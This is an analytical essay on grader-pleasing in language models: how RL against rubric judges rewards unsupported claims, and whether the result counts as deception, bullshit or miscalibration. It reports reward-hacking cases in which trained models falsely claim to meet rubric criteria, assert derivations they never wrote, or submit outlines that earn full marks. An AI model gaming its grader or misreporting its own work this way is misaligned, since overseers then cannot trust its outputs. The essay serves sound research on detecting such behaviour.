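# Whether a model trained to please its grader is deceiving, bullshitting or miscalibrated

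## How training comes to reward claims a model cannot support

A large language model produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Developers first fit it to a very large body of text and then train it further on tasks, often by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, a grader scores them, and an update makes the high-scoring answers more likely. The grader can be a person, a short program, a reward model (a network trained on people's ratings to predict a score) or a second language model acting as a judge.

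Graders often cannot check the claims in an answer. An unsupported claim is one for which the model lacks adequate evidence, even if it happens to be true. If such claims score well, training makes them more common. The result could be called deception, bullshit or miscalibration, and the choice matters because each name implies a different prediction about what the model will do elsewhere. A neutral name is grader-pleasing, which means a learned tendency to produce what the grader scores highly, including unsupported claims, whatever the reason.

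*Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) breaks one round of a widely used training method into four steps. The model draws a group of answers to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then computes each answer's "advantage" by subtracting the group's average score from the answer's score and dividing by the spread of the group's scores. Finally, the update raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Whether an answer is true affects this process only through its score. If two answers out of eight score 1 and six score 0, the average is 0.25, and the advantages are about 1.7 for the answers that scored 1 and −0.6 for the rest. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

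For arithmetic or code, the grader can be a program that compares the final number with an answer key or runs tests. These checkers also make mistakes. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, found that answer-matching rules fail mostly by rejecting correct answers in an unexpected format, while language-model judges tend to fail by accepting wrong ones.

### Rubrics and judges

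Medical advice or an explanation of a physics problem has no answer key. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, dealt with this by giving every prompt its own rubric, a weighted list of criteria that a grader marks as met or unmet. A language model wrote the rubrics, 7 to 20 items each, from reference answers, and another language model did the marking. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

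reward = (sum of the weights of the criteria met) ÷ (sum of all the weights)

Checking an exact answer is a special case of grading with a rubric, one that has a single item. People have good reason to train with rubrics, because the best variant improved scores on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, by up to 31% relative to training on a judge's plain 1–10 rating.

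*OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gives a few criteria for grading answers to a question about how the pH of water depends on temperature. An answer earns 10 points for stating that the pH of pure water changes with temperature, 9 for mentioning that water's self-ionization absorbs heat, and 4 for noting that a pH value should come with the temperature of the measurement. If these three were the whole rubric, an answer that met the first and third but not the second would score 14 out of 23, or 0.61. Some rubrics also include negative weights for bad behaviour. In this version, those weights reduce the numerator but are left out of the denominator, so a score can fall below zero.

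The judge in that study was a model that read the conversation and the numbered criteria, then marked each criterion true or false without explanation. So another model's response met a criterion requiring a derivation if the judge, reading the text in a single pass, marked a derivation as present.

### The missing derivation

The running example of an unsupported claim comes from the same study, published in October 2026. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of preparing a small student model for rubric-based reinforcement learning. In both, a larger teacher model is given the rubric but the student is not. In supervised fine-tuning, the teacher writes four complete answers per question, and the student learns to reproduce them. The teacher was instructed to maximize the total score without mentioning the rubric, the points or the scoring. In on-policy distillation, the student writes its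 own answer, and at each position the teacher supplies only its probabilities for the next token, which the student learns to match. Both students then went through reinforcement learning against the same judge, the open-weight model Qwen3-32B.

One science prompt asks for a derivation of a Boltzmann distribution and its partition function under a minimum-separation constraint. (The distribution gives the probability of each state of a physical system from its energy, and the partition function is the sum that makes those probabilities add up to one.) After 600 steps of reinforcement learning, the fine-tuned student described an answer without deriving it. Its response listed the combinatorial count, the partition function and the final distribution in order, and included a claim that the full derivation was covered and the sentence "The response meets the rubric criteria." The judge scored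 this response 1.000. It gave 0.648 to the distilled student's response, which wrote out the partition function as a sum over the permitted arrangements and gave the formula for the probability of each one.

The winning answer also included a claim that it was at least 7,000 words long. This is almost certainly false, since 7,000 words of English would normally exceed the judge's default context of 8,192 tokens.

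A keyword search at step 600 flagged 75.2% of the fine-tuned student's responses for referring to the rubric or to their own correctness, compared with 1.7% of the distilled student's. Wang and colleagues then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses, with instructions to give no credit for claims of correctness or compliance alone and to quote supporting text for every content criterion.

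| Preparation before reinforcement learning | Share flagged | Original score | Score after regrading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 75.2% | 0.830 | 0.404 |
| On-policy distillation | 1.7% | 0.894 | 0.889 |

A further check removed credit where the quotation was missing or was only a heading, but this accounted for little of the drop (from 0.422 to 0.404). Nearly all of it came from the judge regrading the same answers under new instructions. So Qwen3-32B could distinguish a derivation from a claim to have given one, at least much of the time, but the original prompt didn't include an instruction to do so.

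The bottom row of the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because only flagged responses were regraded. With 1.7% flagged, the distilled student's score could hardly have changed. The row shows that the telltale phrases were rare, but it is little evidence either way about subtler tricks. The fall to 0.404 also comes from one run at one stage. In the paper's main comparison, a different judge, GPT-4o-mini, strictly graded every held-out response, and the two methods scored much closer on science questions, at 0.682 against 0.735 for the smaller student and 0.815 against 0.829 for the larger. None of this makes up for the missing derivation, but it is a reason not to treat a halved score as the normal result of fine-tuning.

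Wang and colleagues suggest that the student's remarks about compliance may have begun in the answers it was trained to imitate. The teacher saw the rubric and was told to maximize the score, so it may have mixed such remarks in with the real content. A student that learns to copy whole answers copies the remarks too, and reinforcement learning then amplifies them whenever the judge wrongly counts them as evidence. A second run fits this explanation only partly. The teacher was asked for a complete answer, without the instruction to maximize the score, but the student still hacked the grader, this time by writing outlines. Asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it wrote instructions to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance, did neither, and received 30 points out of 30. A rule for spotting such outlines flagged 42.6% of responses by step 896, and regrading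 cut the mean score from 0.677 to 0.362. These outlines are hard to call lies, because an instruction such as "discuss the performance implications" asserts nothing.

Other work makes the imitation explanation more plausible. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) argue that training can reinforce a pattern only if the model already produces it sometimes and the judge accepts it. From how often each happens, they could largely predict which loophole a model would exploit first. In an experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, hacking made up only 1.2% of the imitated examples, yet two of six models adopted it within 100 steps of reinforcement learning.

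In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested the judge's role more cleanly by adding a bonus for explicit self-praise to an ordinary judge. The score with the bonus kept rising while the score without it stalled or fell. This is reward hacking, which means raising the training score without doing what the score's designers wanted it to measure. On HealthBench the model ended at 36.1, below both its starting score of 42.8 and the 47.4 it reached when the judge had no bonus.

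### How much new credit is undeserved

A keyword search can easily find boasts about the rubric, but most undeserved credit probably looks more ordinary. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured it in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions under either a weak grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a strong one (GPT-OSS-120B). Every 25 steps, they picked out the criteria that the grader had just begun to mark as met and used three frontier models from different companies to check whether the answer met them. They counted a new credit as undeserved only if it failed all three checks. Their measure is the share of newly earned credit, by rubric weight, that was undeserved.

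| Grader in training | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | 39%, rising to 65% | 63%, rising to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The trend matters more than the level, since some criteria will flip from unmet to met by chance between any two checkpoints. According to the panel, most of the criteria that the weak grader was newly crediting by the end of training were not met. The panel consists of language models, but its unanimous rejections matched human experts' judgments reasonably well (about 80 on macro-F1, a 0–100 measure of agreement).

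The weak grader did not look terrible before training. On the untrained model's answers, it agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. But a test like that covers only the answers the model gives at the time, and training moves the model towards answers the grader gets wrong.

In about a third of the cases where the grader gave undeserved credit, the answer met only one part of a two-part criterion. In roughly another third, the grader treated something absent as present, for instance by inferring a claim that the answer never stated, which is close to what happened with the derivation. Mahmoud and colleagues also found that rubrics put 90.2% of their weight on content being present and only 3.6% on verified correctness. This may help explain why the strong grader did not fully solve the problem. On medical questions under that grader, judges with the rubric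 preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, found that models trained against small reasoning judges learned outputs that also misled two larger judges, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1.

### The incentive in numbers

A small calculation, which is an illustration and comes from none of these studies, shows when it pays to make a claim. Suppose the grader accepts true claims at rate a and false claims at rate b. Let p be the model's credence in a claim, meaning the probability the model assigns to it, as researchers measure it from outputs or internal activations (the word implies nothing about consciousness). The claim earns a when it is true and b when it is false, so on average it earns

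pa + (1 − p)b = b + p(a − b)

This assumes that the credences are calibrated, so that claims at credence 0.7 are true about 70% of the time.

| Grader | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a = 0.9, b = 0.3 | 0.84 | 0.60 | 0.36 |
| a = 0.8, b = 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| a = 0.4, b = 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

When a is greater than b, a claim that is more likely to be true scores higher, as it should. But a claim that is 90% likely to be false still scores 0.36, as the right-hand end of the row shows, and leaving it out scores nothing if the criterion only rewards presence. Even a fairly good grader therefore favours the more likely of two claims but gives the model no reason to stay silent when both are probably false. Only a penalty for false claims, or credit for admitting ignorance, would give it a reason.

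With a equal to b, truth drops out of the reward altogether. The model earns 0.80 for anything that has the right form.

When a is below b, the grader rewards falsehood more. *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) gives a concrete case. The task demanded a single percentage for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes, but the evidence supplied with it contained no such number. A language model wrote the rubric, which gave full credit on one criterion for "0.0%" on the grounds that no trials meant zero probability. An answer of 0.0% scored 100 out of 100, and an honest answer explaining that the evidence gives no figure scored 36. A second model had written the 0.0% answer specifically to beat the rubric, so the case shows that the rubric would reward such an answer, but not that training would produce one. Across 150 such tasks, rubrics from eleven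 models rewarded a dishonest answer at least as highly as the honest one in 8% to 26% of cases. These rates depend heavily on the model that checks the answers. On a harder subset, changing only that model's configuration moved one rate from 33% to 76%.

The sign of a − b also matters in a more elaborate analysis by Rad and colleagues, who model training as competition between good and bad answers. They predict that bad answers die out if a − b is positive and take over if it is negative, and that their share drifts if it is zero. When they trained on Python problems with deliberately corrupted scores, the results switched from improvement to decline as a − b crossed zero, as predicted.

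A single pair of rates can mislead, though, because a real grader makes more errors on some kinds of claims than on others. Gupta and Joshi conclude that errors a model can learn to trigger do far more damage than random ones. In one arithmetic experiment they review, the grader accepted any wrong answer that contained the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. A judge can have a well above b over all claims and still accept one kind of sentence almost every time, as seems to have happened with "The response meets the rubric criteria".

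This analysis describes the incentive, not what happens inside the model. Although p appears in the formula, the training update does not use it. The update makes high-scoring text more likely whether the model tracks the truth of its claims, ignores it or does not represent it at all.

That leaves open how to classify the missing-derivation answer. It may be miscalibration, if the model assigns too high a probability to having supplied the derivation. It may be bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, if the model makes the claim without regard for whether it is true. Intentional deception would require the model to believe the claim is false or misleading and to make it in order to give the judge a false belief. Functional deception requires only that the claim persists because it misleads the judge to the model's advantage, even if the model doesn't intend to mislead.

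## Miscalibration: confidence that does not match accuracy

The mildest way to classify the missing-derivation answer is to call it a bad estimate. A model's credences, like a weather forecaster's chances of rain, are calibrated if they match how often the claims are true. The model is overconfident if fewer claims are true than its credences imply, and underconfident if more are.

Calibration is a property of many claims taken together. A single false claim made with 90% confidence is no evidence of miscalibration, because a well-calibrated model should be wrong about one in ten such claims.

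The usual measure of miscalibration is expected calibration error. Researchers sort claims into bins by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of claims in it.

| Confidence | Claims | True | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 50 | 35 | 70% | 0.20 |

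The calibration error is (20 × 0 + 30 × 0.10 + 50 × 0.20) ÷ 100 = 0.13, where zero is perfect calibration. A model can score zero without being able to tell true claims from false ones. Here 63 of the 100 claims are true, so a model that gave every claim 63% confidence would score zero. Many researchers therefore also report the Brier score, the average squared difference between the confidence and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false). A good Brier score requires both calibration and some ability to tell true claims from false ones.

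### A wrong credence or an excessive assertion

"Miscalibration" covers two different failures. In one, the model's credence is wrong, as when it assigns 0.9 to a kind of claim that is true 60% of the time. In the other, the credence is accurate but the model sounds more confident than that credence warrants, as when it assigns 0.3 to a kind of claim that is true 30% of the time but states the claim as fact. Someone who sees only the text can't tell these failures apart.

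*Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) uses the term "faithful calibration" for getting the second step right, which means that the decisiveness of a model's wording matches its internal confidence, whether or not that confidence fits the facts.

There is decent evidence that models' stated confidence often fails to reflect their internal estimates of accuracy. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that chat models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, when simply asked for a percentage, give a near-maximum figure over 90% of the time, whether their answer is right or wrong. The spread of the same models' token probabilities separates right answers from wrong ones much better. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) located a well-calibrated estimate of accuracy in models' internal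 activations, and found that stated confidence varied along an almost unrelated direction. Adjusting the stated confidence to match the internal estimate cut calibration error by a factor of four to seven. An improvement that large suggests that the main problem was how the models reported their confidence, rather than the underlying estimates.

### Why a model that doesn't know still answers

The best-known account of how training produces confident errors is *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. They argued that pretraining (the first stage, in which a model learns to predict text) makes some errors unavoidable, and that the usual way of grading models then rewards guessing.

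The pretraining half of the argument turns a language model into a sorter. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half random errors, and try to separate the two. A language model can do this if it counts a statement as valid whenever it gives that statement more than a certain probability. But if it passes an error as valid, it has given that error a substantial probability, so it will sometimes write it. Adding up these cases gives a lower bound:

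error rate ≥ 2 × (sorting error rate) − (number of valid statements ÷ number of possible errors) − δ

The last term, δ, measures one simple kind of miscalibration. For birthdays, the second term is tiny because each person has 364 wrong dates for every right one. If someone's birthday never appeared in the training text, no pattern distinguishes the right date from the others, so the sorter can do little better than a coin flip and the bound is close to 1. The share of facts that appear exactly once in the training text gives an estimate of how much the text leaves out. So if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This holds even if the training text contains no errors and plenty of examples of "I don't know".

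Pretraining also keeps δ small. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) explain why with an example in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A model that is 70% confident on questions it gets right 60% of the time could predict text better just by lowering its confidence on those questions, and training tends to find such easy improvements.

So the errors in this argument come from a well-calibrated model. A model that has never seen someone's birthday might reasonably give each date a probability of 1 in 365. If it has to write a date, it will almost certainly be wrong, even though its credences were reasonable. Kalai and colleagues accept that such errors are inevitable only for pretrained models. A system that looked up answers in a fixed list and otherwise said "I don't know" would never make them.

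Later training could teach a model to do something like that, but the second half of the argument is that guessing persists because most tests reward it. They give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than admitting ignorance. Of ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues checked, nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could score it below an answer containing made-up facts.

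This half of the argument is weaker than the first because a benchmark score is not a training reward. Developers can penalize errors in training and still report plain accuracy. Kalai and colleagues respond that developers use these scores to choose data, methods and models, which is plausible but hard to measure. The argument applies much more directly to a model trained to please its grader, because the grader's score is the reward.

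*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the expanded version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. Each model answered the questions once with an ordinary prompt and once after being told that only right answers earn credit.

| Model and prompt | Right | Wrong | No answer |
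|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, ordinary | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| o4-mini, ordinary | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% |

The bottom two rows show that the two models have about the same knowledge. Under the ordinary prompt, o4-mini has higher accuracy but also makes nearly four times as many errors. The extra errors come from a difference in when each model answers or abstains.

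GPT-5-mini also seems to have been fairly good at skipping questions it would have got wrong. When it was told to guess, the share of questions it answered rose by about 62 percentage points, but the share it got right rose by only about 6. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on roughly 9% of the questions it had skipped, compared with 43% of those it had answered.

### A penalty that makes silence pay

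Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence threshold t in the question and scoring accordingly. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. A model with credence p in its answer can then expect

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

Answering scores better than not answering when this is above zero. Multiplying by (1 − t) gives p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. With this penalty, answering is therefore worthwhile only when the credence p exceeds the threshold t.

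With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = 3 points. (The 2025 paper misprints this as 2, and the 2026 version has the right figure.) If the model's credence in its answer is 0.3, answering has an expected score of 0.3 − 0.7 × 3 = −1.8 points, so the model should say it doesn't know. Under ordinary grading, where t is zero, the same guess has an expected score of +0.3.

| Credence | t = 0 (no penalty) | t = 0.5 (costs 1) | t = 0.75 (costs 3) | t = 0.9 (costs 9) |
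|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.4 | −1.8 | −6.0 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 | −1.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |

The rule assumes a grader that can tell right from wrong. With a fallible grader, p must instead be the chance that the grader *accepts* the claim. The grader from the previous section accepts 80% of claims whether they are true or false. At t = 0.75, every claim is therefore worth 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points on average, so even a claim the model is sure is false scores higher than not answering. Kalai and colleagues' papers don't include this extension, but it matters here because grader-pleasing arises where graders can't check claims.

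Stating the threshold also lets researchers measure calibration without asking the model for a percentage. Kalai and colleagues tried this on four leading models of the time, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four declined to answer more often as the threshold rose, but not nearly often enough. With penalties of 3 and 9 for wrong answers, they all scored below zero, so a model that never answered would have beaten them. This is strong evidence of overconfident behaviour, though it can't show whether the models' credences were too high or they answered despite low credences.

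### What later training does to calibration

In 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining but noticeably worse calibrated after reinforcement learning. For a while this was the standard view of how reinforcement learning affects calibration. Work from 2025 and 2026 supports part of that view but suggests the rest is more complicated.

The broadest test is by Nakkiran and colleagues, who ran more than 650 evaluations on models of many sizes. They sampled 50 answers to each question, grouped the answers by meaning, and took the share of the largest group as the model's confidence. Pretrained models that answered directly, including small ones, were nearly always well calibrated, but models with further training were often overconfident. In a cleaner comparison within one family of models, the version trained only to imitate example answers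 stayed fairly well calibrated, while the version then trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers became much less calibrated. This fits their theory, since imitation, unlike preference training, uses the same kind of objective as pretraining.

Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared six open models before and after they were turned into chat assistants. Calibration error on multiple-choice questions rose by 0.131 on average, which is about as large as the entire error in the invented table above. The increase varied widely between models. It was 0.022 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 and 0.322 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, and the two smallest models accounted for two-thirds of the total increase across the six.

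A model can become more overconfident even when its reward is always correct. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems with checkable answers. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Their measure of overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, so most of the overconfidence was there before this training started. They attribute the increase to the right-or-wrong reward, which is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct answer, so the model gains nothing by keeping any doubt.

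Some recent models, however, are fairly well calibrated when asked to state their confidence as a number. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private multiple-choice questions. Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score of 0.103, where lower is better, and was underconfident on all four types of question. Five of the 15 models scored worse than 0.1875, the expected score for guessing at random among four options and reporting 25% confidence. The worst, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 0.367 despite being one of the newer models. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026), the correlation between stated confidence and the chance of being right averaged 0.94 for five models that reason before answering and 0.48 for the others.

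A small company test from September 2026 shows the same variety. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, gave six models an easy 102-item quiz on reading charts.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 97.8% | 84.3% | +13.5 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 97.9% | 97.1% | +0.8 |
| Muse-Spark 1.2 | 93.6% | 95.1% | −1.5 |
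| Grok-4.6 | 88.7% | 94.1% | −5.4 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 89.9% | 96.1% | −6.2 |
| Fable 5 | 89.3% | 97.1% | −7.8 |

Four of the six were underconfident by this measure. But averages like these can make a model look better than it is, for the same reason that "63% for everything" scored a perfect zero. Sánchez reports that on harder questions, where the evidence was mixed in with irrelevant documents, models stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong.

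So later training doesn't always make models overconfident, at least on short questions that ask for a percentage. It often does, and *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) attributes this to developers improving what they measure and mostly not measuring calibration. But a rubric-graded essay is a much less favourable setting than any of these tests, because it contains dozens of claims, nobody asks for a percentage, and a hedge may lose points.

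### Does the missing derivation fit?

Classifying grader-pleasing as miscalibration is attractive because the explanation assumes so little. A reward that never gives credit for declining to answer is enough to make a model assert too much. The model needs no concept of an audience, no intention to mislead and nothing to hide. A student who guesses on a multiple-choice exam isn't deceiving the examiner, and it would be odd to set a higher bar for calling a language model a guesser.

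Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give some support to this view in *From Hallucination to Scheming*. They separate misleading output that is a side effect of training from output that a model selects because misleading someone serves a goal. To establish the second, they ask for evidence that the model has a goal, represents that misleading someone would advance it, and selects the output for that reason. For now, they place the gaming of training objectives in the first group. However, they call both groups deception, because they define the word by its effect on the recipient.

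The pretraining argument about unseen facts can explain why a model gets a birthday wrong, since the model may never have seen that date. It doesn't explain a false claim that an answer contains a full derivation, because the model has the answer in its context. If the claim came early in the response, it could have been a mistaken forecast of text still to be written, but that explanation no longer applies once the text has been written.

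Of the claims in that response, the derivation claim looks the hardest to excuse. The student never saw the rubric, so "The response meets the rubric criteria" is partly a guess, and high confidence in it could be an ordinary mistake. The claim of at least 7,000 words might be one too. Models process tokens rather than words, and Kalai and colleagues give letter-counting as an example of an error that comes from this kind of poor fit.

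A defender of the calibration view can still argue that the student misjudged its own work. The most useful evidence is from Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, who showed models the same answer either as their own or as the user's. On average, the models were 16 to 27 percentage points more confident in the answer when it was presented as their own, depending on how the researchers asked. A model with that bias might really be confident that it had derived something it had only listed. But the study measured confidence that multiple-choice answers were correct. Mistaking a list of headings for a derivation would be a much cruder error, and the bias alone doesn't look large enough to explain it.

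Suppose instead that the student's credence in the claim was 0.3, and that this was about right. Whether a flat assertion is then too confident depends on what readers take it to mean. Everyone knows that an answer on a multiple-choice exam may be a guess, but someone reading a physics explanation takes "the full derivation is covered" as close to a guarantee. Kalai and colleagues distinguish guessing on multiple-choice questions from bluffing on written exams. The derivation claim is much more like the bluff, which earns marks only if the examiner doesn't notice it.

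A model that habitually asserts claims to which it assigns a probability of 0.3 is still miscalibrated, in the sense that the confidence of its text exceeds its accuracy. But the problem isn't merely miscalibration, because the model's probability estimates are already good, and improving them wouldn't change what it asserts.

How much miscalibration can explain depends on whether the model's credence affects what it claims. A model trained to guess by an accurate grader makes claims at too low a credence, but it still has a reason to choose the likeliest answer, and its credence determines which answer that is. Such a model can fairly be called overconfident. If the grader accepts true and false claims equally often, the model no longer has that reason. If the student would have claimed a full derivation just as readily at a credence of 0.03 as at 0.3 or 0.9, then its credence affects neither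 whether it makes the claim nor which claim it makes. Calling the result overconfident would describe the text correctly but leave out its cause, which is a way of speaking that doesn't depend on the truth.

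## Bullshit: speech indifferent to truth

*On Bullshit* (Frankfurt, 2005; originally a 1986 essay) defines "bullshit" as a technical term for speech that doesn't depend on the truth. One of its examples is a Fourth of July speaker who goes on about a blessed country and its divinely guided founders. He may not believe a word of it, but he isn't lying, because he wants the audience to think he is a patriot and doesn't care what they believe about American history.

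In a much smaller example, Fania Pascal was recovering from having her tonsils out and told the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein that she felt like a dog that had been run over. Wittgenstein replied in disgust that she didn't know what a run-over dog feels like. Frankfurt finds the reaction absurdly intolerant but thinks the complaint has some merit. Pascal knew that she felt bad, but her description went further, and she had given no thought to whether the extra part was accurate. Frankfurt takes "this indifference to how things really are" to be the essence of bullshit.

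A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth. Someone who lies about the money in their pocket must have a view about how much is there and pick a false figure that fits what the listener already knows. A bullshitter needs no such view and can make up the surrounding facts as well. Frankfurt adds that most people treat a statement's falsehood as a reason not to make it, though other reasons can outweigh it. Someone who loves lying for its own sake treats it as a reason to make the statement, while a bullshitter doesn't treat it as a reason either way.

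It follows that a statement made without regard for the truth is bullshit even if it happens to be true, just as a perfect counterfeit is still fake because of how it was made.

Liars and bullshitters both pretend to be telling the truth as they see it. A liar is hiding an attempt to make the listener believe something false, while a bullshitter is hiding that they don't care whether what they say is true. Frankfurt doesn't call speech bullshit if it lacks this pretence, so friends who try out wild opinions about politics or religion aren't bullshitting each other, since they all know that nobody is committed to what they say.

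### The argument that chatbots bullshit

In 2024 the philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued that "bullshit" describes chatbots' false statements better than "lies" or "hallucinations" does. In the 2026 talk *Output first*, Wyatt credits them with starting the recent debate. They object to "hallucination" because it suggests that a model is trying to perceive the world and failing, when in their view it isn't trying to represent the world at all.

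They noticed that Frankfurt's account combines a lack of concern for truth with an attempt to hide it, and that some of his own examples have only the lack of concern. Pascal was hardly trying to fool Wittgenstein about how much she knew about dogs. They therefore distinguished soft bullshit, which requires only the lack of concern, from hard bullshit, which also requires an intention to mislead the audience about what the speaker is up to. Their argument that ChatGPT produces at least soft bullshit goes roughly like this:

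1. An utterance is bullshit if its speaker is indifferent to whether it is true.
2. ChatGPT either has intentions or has none.
3. If it has none, it doesn't intend to say what is true, so it is indifferent.
4. If it has some, its design shows what they are. Its developers built it to produce convincing, human-like text, and accuracy is at most a side effect of that.
5. So it is indifferent either way.

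The three philosophers answer the objection that a rock would also count as a bullshitter, since it doesn't intend to tell the truth either. They say that ChatGPT, unlike a rock, produces meaningful sentences that look like claims and is designed to make them convincing.

Step 4 is the weak one. Hicks, Humphries and Slater accept that true sentences are often likely continuations of a text, but reply that good bullshit usually contains some truth too. That is a fair point about next-word prediction. But developers train chat models further after that stage, sometimes with rewards for correct answers, and a description of next-word prediction can't show what the later training does.

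Their case for hard bullshit is more tentative. In one version, the intention to mislead belongs to the user, such as a student who hands in a chatbot's essay and wants the reader to think that an attentive person wrote it. Another version relies on how training shapes ChatGPT's function. Training keeps some ways of producing text and discards others, a little like natural selection, and some philosophers hold that a history of selection can give a thing something like goals. If so, ChatGPT's goal is to seem like an ordinary conversational partner, which misleads people about what it is doing. They also borrow Daniel Dennett's idea that it can be reasonable to attribute intentions to a system when doing so predicts its behaviour. They think people will predict ChatGPT better by assuming that it is trying to pass for a person than by assuming that it is trying to inform them.

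That last claim is testable, and it looks doubtful for a model that can look up sources and correct itself. The argument from function has a different problem, because philosophers disagree about what gives an artefact its function. Routledge (2025), in *Has the world gone botshit crazy?*, distinguishes several accounts of function and concludes that the whole line of criticism has implausible implications. If what users want from a chatbot helps determine its function, giving correct information is plausibly part of that function.

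### Good answers as bullshit

The best-known objection comes from Gunkel and Coghlan (2025), and Wyatt illustrates it with two cases. In one, ChatGPT lists five recent articles on a philosophical topic, none of which exists. In the other, Claude reviews a draft paper and points out real flaws that the author missed. Most people would call the list bullshit and the review useful. But by the argument above, both are bullshit, because the same process produced them and that process is indifferent to truth.

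Some writers accept that all of a chatbot's output is bullshit. The University of Kent's *Learning from AI's Bullshit* describes a chatbot as bullshitting about the capital of Canada whether or not it names the right city, then asks whether people can learn from such a source. This view is consistent with the point about counterfeits, and it isn't absurd. But if the word covers every output, we can't use it to tell the invented list from the useful review, or to explain why some kinds of training make things worse.

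Gunkel and Coghlan prefer to apply the word "bullshit" to the output rather than the process behind it. Wyatt develops this into a definition on which an assertion offered as a contribution to an inquiry is bullshit if it furthers none of the inquiry's aims. The invented list is bullshit because it doesn't help anyone find articles. The definition also covers a case that Wyatt takes from the philosopher Florian Cova, in which a waiter describes a dish as "the Prince of the Seas in his Sauce of the Fruits of Provence" and then brings sardines in oil. The name sounds much more informative than it is, but it does loosely describe the dish, so indifference to truth isn't quite the problem.

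This definition separates good answers from bad ones, but it doesn't distinguish between lies, careless remarks and honest mistakes. All three can fail to further an inquiry, so all three can count as bullshit. Someone deciding how to retrain a model that pleases its grader needs to know which of the three the model is producing.

It seems better to keep Frankfurt's idea but drop the claim that it applies to language models in general. *ChatGPT is not bullshit*, an article in Times Higher Education, compares a model to a compass, which detects only the Earth's magnetic field but still helps people find north. A model that learns likely words can track truth in the same indirect way. This tracking can fail, just as a compass next to a magnet will follow the magnet. Finding out what an output depends on requires testing cases where the truth and the other influence would lead to different outputs.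 The answer may differ between models, and between kinds of claim made by one model.

### Indifference without a mind

A different objection is that indifference is itself an attitude, so a system without attitudes can't have it. Hicks, Humphries and Slater reply that by indifference they mean only the absence of concern. Fisher (2024) grants them this but doubts that a model without intentions *says* anything, and something that says nothing can't be indifferent to the truth of what it says. Wind in the trees can make a sound like "shhh" without telling anyone to be quiet, and stones on a beach can happen to spell "hi" without greeting anyone.

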